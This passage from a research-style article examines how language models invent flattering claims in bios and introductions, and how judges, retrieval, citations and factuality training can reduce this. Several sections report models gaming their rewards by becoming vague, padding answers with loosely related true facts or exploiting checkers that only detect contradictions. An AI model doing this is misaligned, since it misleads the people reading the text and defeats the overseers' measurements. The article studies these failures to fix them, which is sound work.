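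Removing names before publication may not be enough to hide people's identities. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individuals, withheld the full answers because they contained personal data that the people had not provided. It published coded data instead, replaced 26 people's names with pseudonyms, and masked 66 web addresses built from people's names. A bio is even harder to disguise because an unusual combination of employer, project and date can identify someone without a name.

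Fictional subjects greatly reduce the risk but don't remove it. Takano's résumés had no names or contact details, and the model sometimes made them up. Takano did not publish the made-up details, which was sensible because an invented name or phone number may belong to a real person.

### Can a model do the checking?

People can't easily check thousands of drafts, so a large test will need automated judges. Monperrus tested five models in this role. He gave each judge a bio and a master list of the false claims he had found across all the models' bios, then asked which of them appeared in the text:

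| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Precision is the share of the judge's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of the known errors that it found. F1 combines the two. Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge, although it had made four errors in its own bio of Monperrus. GPT-5.2 had made no errors in its bio and came third as a judge.

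The judges only had to match the text to a list of known errors. Monperrus points out that this method can't find new ones. If the next model credits him with a prize that no earlier model invented, the prize won't be on the list. So an F1 of 0.93 doesn't mean that a model can find 93% of the false claims in a new bio.

A list of true facts works better for new drafts, because a judge can flag anything that doesn't follow from it. Takano gave such a list to a judge model from a different company than the writing model, because models tend to favour their own output. After Takano rechecked the judge's three disagreements with the human reviewer, the judge was found to be correct on 18 of 20 résumés. But this only tested whether the judge could detect that a résumé contained some fault, not whether it found every fault.

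One way to measure what a judge misses is to plant errors in the text. For *HalluVerse25*, Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025) had GPT-4 put errors into true sentences from Wikipedia biographies, and two people checked the results in each language. One sentence about a man's brother and wives became a claim that he had won the Nobel Prize for Physics during Muhammad's lifetime. A test of promotional writing needs subtler errors, such as changing a course to a professorship or dropping "basic" before a skill. Researchers can plant a known number of each kind and count how many the judge finds.

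The judge's measured precision and recall can then be used to correct its totals. If it reports 100 errors with a precision of 0.65, about 65 are real. If its recall is 0.88, the drafts probably contain about 74 real errors in total. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, so people should still read a random sample of drafts, including some that the judge passed.

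The judge also has to be independent of any tool that helped write the drafts. Indukuri and Agrawal used the same software to remove wrongly added cloud services from résumés and to count those that remained. The count was always zero when the tool was on, and they warn that this is not an independent measurement. A writing system that deletes everything its own checker flags will always pass that checker, even if it leaves in invented prizes that the checker can't detect.

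## Can models be trained to praise only what they can support?

Several research teams have trained models to write more accurate bios, often with large improvements. But the teams counted all false claims together and did not test speaker introductions or recommendation letters. Training that reduces false claims in general probably also reduces invented praise, but this has not been tested.

### Early experiments with biographies

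The first experiments used Llama models that are now old. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a model write ten short bios of each of 296 well-known people. They scored the bios for accuracy, paired them up, and trained the model to favour the better one in each pair. They tried two ways of scoring:

- **Wikipedia:** software checks what share of the bio's claims Wikipedia supports.
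- **Agreement:** GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A Llama model answers it 20 times, and the score is the share of answers in the largest matching group. This needs no reference text, but a mistake that the model repeats consistently will score well.

A Llama 2 model trained only to imitate sample bios averaged 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect facts per bio when it wrote about 59 other people. Training with the Wikipedia scores changed this to 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect, and training with the agreement scores changed it to 11.3 and 2.1. Human checkers confirmed the improvement on an older Llama model, which they rated 58% accurate before the Wikipedia training and 85% after. The trained models sounded less conversational and sometimes described events in a person's life out of order, which matters more in a speech than in a reference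 work.

Training a model on accurate bios can make its own bios less accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (*FLAME*, 2024) gave a small Llama 2 model access to retrieved documents, which raised the supported share of its claims from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the same model, without the documents, to prefer these better bios to its own. Its supported share fell from 39.1% to 23.5%, and its errors rose from 22 to 35 per bio. Lin and colleagues think the better bios contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to state things it had no information about.

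Ordinary chatbot training had a similar effect on a larger Llama 2 model. When Lin and colleagues showed the model just five sample bios, it produced 15.3 correct and 13.5 false facts per bio. After standard training on human-written answers and preferences, it produced 24.6 correct and 35.0 false ones. They also tried training the model on its own answers to factual requests and adding preference pairs chosen for accuracy. With this method, 47.9% of the facts were supported, compared with 42.3% after standard training, and the model was no worse at following instructions. The experiment supports the suspicion that preference training encourages invention, though it doesn't show whether the extra false facts were flattering.

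Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model facing an unfamiliar question tends to fall back on the kind of answer it learned to give to unfamiliar questions in training. They trained one model to answer "I don't know" to quiz questions it found unfamiliar, and another to give the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions. Only the first model became more likely to say "I don't know" as questions got less familiar.

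Reward models have the same weakness and can give high scores to claims about obscure people that they can't assess. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on graded bios from GPT-3.5 and another on graded bios from the same Llama 2 model they wanted to improve. The second gave lower scores to unfamiliar material, because Llama's bios of unfamiliar people had mostly been wrong. The share of claims in new bios that were true was 47% before training with either reward model, 53% after training with the first and 64% after training with the second.

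Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to say how sure it was. A simulated reader used the model's text to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a quiz question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Text that made the reader confidently wrong therefore earned a very low reward. They had not trained the model on bios, but its bios were more accurate than those of a version trained only for correct answers (46.8% compared with 39.9%), and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was smaller (0.27 compared with 0.60).

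Its bio of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne gives "90% confidence" that he has won several design awards, including the Loeb Award, but the best-known Loeb Awards are for business journalism. A model can be better calibrated on average and still assign high confidence to a doubtful award. Few people would want to read its percentages aloud at an event, either.

| Experiment | Comparison | Supported share before | After |
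|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | imitation of sample bios | 70.1% | 89.5% |
| Kang and colleagues | imitation of human-written bios | 47% | 64% |
| Lin and colleagues | standard chatbot training | 42.3% | 47.9% |
| Band and colleagues | training for correct answers only | 39.9% | 46.8% |

The table can't rank the methods, because the teams used different people, models and checkers.

### Raising the score without knowing more

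Band and colleagues attribute some of their model's accuracy to less precise claims. "He worked in motor racing" is less likely to be wrong than "he joined Ferrari in 1996", so a model can raise its accuracy score by being vague. It can also raise the score by writing less or by substituting true statements about something else.

Early in their work on *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) met the last problem, an answer that is detailed and accurate but hardly about the person. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

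They used online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and a program scores them. For each request, the model writes several answers, and the training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Their reward is:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the number of all checkable claims. $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and relevance count. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also slightly penalizes short answers, since an answer with one supported claim out of one scores 1/2, while an answer with ten out of ten scores 10/11.

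To see what each part did, they trained a small Llama 3.1 model with different combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions:

| What the reward counts | Supported share | Supported claims per answer | How often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
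| accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| all three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The second combination scored best on both factual measures but produced the least useful answers, because the model padded them with loosely related facts. Adding relevance lowered accuracy slightly and fixed most of the problem. With accuracy and relevance together, the supported share of claims in bios rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, a large improvement that still left more than half of the claims unsupported.

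*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A checker compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives 0 if anything contradicts them and 1 if nothing does, so adding safe statements earns no extra credit. With a small Qwen3 model, the unsupported share of claims in bios fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. Bios shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything the model stopped writing was unsupported.

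This reward still favours short answers, since an answer with fewer claims is less likely to contradict anything. Chen, Asai and colleagues counter this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. When they set the penalty too low, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers.

The checker looks only for contradictions, which is a bigger problem for promotional writing. Few documents say that a pharmacist has *not* won an award, so "award-winning" would usually pass. The training still reduced unsupported claims, perhaps because the model learned to leave out uncertain ones. But a model that has learned which claims documents can contradict might keep inventing prizes even if it invents fewer birth dates.

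Newer work discourages vague answers by specifying what an answer should contain. *From Refuse to Richness* lists the required information for each question, using a reference document where one exists. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pairs a checklist of facts with a model that scores truthfulness, which avoids slow searches during training. For a bio, the requester's notes can serve as the checklist.

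Padding needs a different remedy. If one of two claims is false, the error rate is 50%, but adding eight trivial true claims lowers it to 10%. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, therefore weights claims by how much information they carry. It also adjusts the penalty for false claims according to how well the answer fulfills its main task.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses the internal activity of the original model to grade how a model in training handles its own doubtful passages. The method could use signals like those that distinguish known from unknown names. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model on bios of 500 people to meet an accuracy level stated in the request, which for a recommendation letter would presumably be 100%. To meet the stated level, the model gives somewhat fewer facts.

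The result closest to writing from notes comes from *KuaFu* (2026), which trained a model to answer questions about long records of users' behaviour. The reward compared each answer with the full original record and penalised both fabrication and omission. On 1,000 test questions, the share of answers with fabrications fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, while completeness stayed at about 91.5%. So a model can learn to keep to a supplied record without giving less complete answers. The questions did not ask for praise, though, and a request for praise creates more pressure to add unsupported claims.

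### A price for wrong guesses

Ordinary grading rewards guessing because a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, in OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination, propose a rule that makes errors cost more. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If its chance of being right is $p$, its average score for answering is:

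$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Answering gains points on average only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. At exactly 75%, the average gain is zero.

Kang and colleagues had already tested a reward of this kind on quiz questions. A correct answer scored 2 points, an error −3 and "I don't know" 0, so guessing was worthwhile only above 60% confidence. The model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" also scored −3, it guessed instead. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes a later method, TruthRL, which also distinguishes between correct answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty, and reports that the method greatly reduced hallucination.

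The rule doesn't stop a model from making errors. With $t = 0.75$, a model that is 80% sure that someone won a prize should state it, and will be wrong one time in five.

### From one answer to a whole introduction

An introduction contains many claims, so the scoring rule has to define what counts as one answer. Suppose the whole text counts as correct only if every claim is true, and the model is 95% sure of each of ten independent claims. The chance that all ten are true is about 60%, so at $t = 0.75$ the model should not write the introduction. With five claims the chance is 77%, and the text is just worth writing. A single claim gives the best average score, so this version of the rule would teach a model to write one sentence.

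Scoring each claim separately and adding up the points removes that problem. Each claim with a 95% chance of being true adds 0.8 points on average, so a draft with ten such claims scores 8 on average, more than a draft that stops at one. But true claims can offset false ones. A draft with ten true claims and an invented award scores 10 − 3 = 7, which beats a draft with six true claims and no false ones. Training that favours the higher-scoring draft would then reinforce the invented award along with the true claims.

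A single threshold also doesn't suit every claim in a bio. A wrong year for a job change is usually a nuisance, but a false medical degree can put patients at risk. Developers could set $t$ at 0.75 for minor details and 0.99 for degrees and prizes, which would make the penalty for a false degree 99 points.

A model can abstain more easily in an introduction than in a quiz, because it can simply leave out a prize it is unsure about. The audience won't notice the omission, and a scoring program can't detect it without a list of the facts that should be there.

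When the requester has supplied notes, the reward for most claims should depend on whether the notes support them, not on how confident the model is. A model may correctly estimate that 80% of people with a certain career have a master's degree, but it shouldn't say that Dana Reyes, the fictional pharmacist, has one unless the notes support it.

### A proposed reward for promotional writing

The following reward is a proposal, and nobody has tested it:

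$$R = P + C + 0.5W - 2U$$

$P$ is the share of checkable claims that the notes support, or 0 if there are no checkable claims. $C$ is coverage of the notes. $W$ is a judge's rating of warmth from 0 to 1, and $U$ is the number of flattering claims without support. Warmth can add at most half a point and each unsupported flattering claim subtracts two, so a warm tone can't make up for an invented award.

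Here is how it would score some drafts about Reyes, with warmth ratings made up for illustration:

| Draft | $P$ | $C$ | $W$ | $U$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrected introduction | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| one plain sentence about the hospital | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| warm welcome with no facts | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| corrected introduction plus "award-winning" | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
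| original draft | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 | −6.7 |

The ranking is sensible as long as the program that extracts claims works. If it mistakes "award-winning" for an opinion, the corrected introduction with the false award scores 2.5 and beats the honest version. The difference is small, but training compares drafts of the same text, so a small, consistent advantage can be enough to teach the model to use the word.

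Training a model with a judge that favours flattering text would make invented praise worse. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded their model with a general quality judge, the share of unsupported claims in its bios rose from 76.2% to 80.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) treats it as widely recognised that reward models often score polished, confident text above plainer, accurate text, but doesn't measure this.

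Developers can hide all the extracted claims from the warmth judge so that it rates only the rest of the text. Claims the extractor misses can still raise the rating, so developers should also read the drafts with the highest warmth ratings, where awards it missed are most likely to appear.

Even a perfect extractor would find no checkable claim in "the most inspiring colleague I have ever known", so a model could raise its warmth rating by expressing ever stronger opinions that the requester doesn't hold. The judge could give full marks to anything warm enough for the occasion, so that extra warmth would earn no further reward.

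The formula also counts an invented criminal conviction as an ordinary unsupported claim, which barely lowers $P$, so any real version would need a heavy penalty for harmful inventions too. It gives no credit for asking a useful question either, so the training should include requests with almost no facts, where the best response is to ask for some.

Developers should track each part of the reward separately. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), training a medical model only for correct final answers raised its combined quality score, an average of five ratings, from 3.42 to 3.65. Correctness, relevance and consistency improved, but factual support fell by 0.43. Someone who saw only the average would have thought the model had become more trustworthy. Adding faithfulness to the evidence as a training goal raised factual support well above its starting level, with almost no loss of correctness.

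### Retrieval, citations and a final check

Other remedies work while the model is writing or afterwards, and most requesters can use them without training anything.

| Remedy | How it deals with an invented award | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | makes the model less likely to write it | expensive, and depends on the reward |
| Retrieval | gives the model real facts to use instead | finds little about obscure people, and may find a namesake |
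| A citation for each claim | shows that the award has no source | a citation can point to a page that doesn't support the claim |
| A check after drafting | removes the award before anyone sees it | misses whatever the checker can't recognise |

Retrieval has the clearest measured results. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, it cut the small Llama 2 model's errors from 22.0 to 15.9 per bio and raised its correct facts from 14.4 to 18.6, with no extra training. But the Llama 2 model still invented some facts, and most entries in Renze's memoir audit still failed when the model used there had excerpts from her records.

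Claim-by-claim citation suits short texts written from notes. If the model has to put a note number after each claim about Reyes, it can cite note 2 for "led the 2019 move to barcode dispensing" but has no note to cite for "award-winning". With four notes, her colleague can check the citations in under a minute and delete the note numbers before the event. Citations to web pages take longer to check, but they still need checking, because unsupported sentences in Perplexity's early bios had citations about as often as supported ones.

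After drafting, a second model can list the draft's claims, compare each with the notes and delete any that the notes don't support. Deleting is safer than rewriting, because a rewrite can introduce new claims. This check works best as a backup to strict instructions given before writing, which prevented more faults in Takano's résumé experiment than a human check removed afterwards. A model might do better or worse than that human reviewer.

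Combining remedies usually helps, but not always. Tian and colleagues trained models for accuracy, then added DoLa, a method that changes how a model chooses each word. DoLa raised the older Llama model's accuracy on bios from 81% to 86%, but lowered Llama 2's from 90% to 87%.

Reyes's colleague doesn't need a specially trained model. He can tell an ordinary one to use only his notes, ask for a note number after each claim, and delete any claim that lacks one. Training matters more when someone types only a name, or when a company generates 500 staff bios and nobody reads them before they go online.
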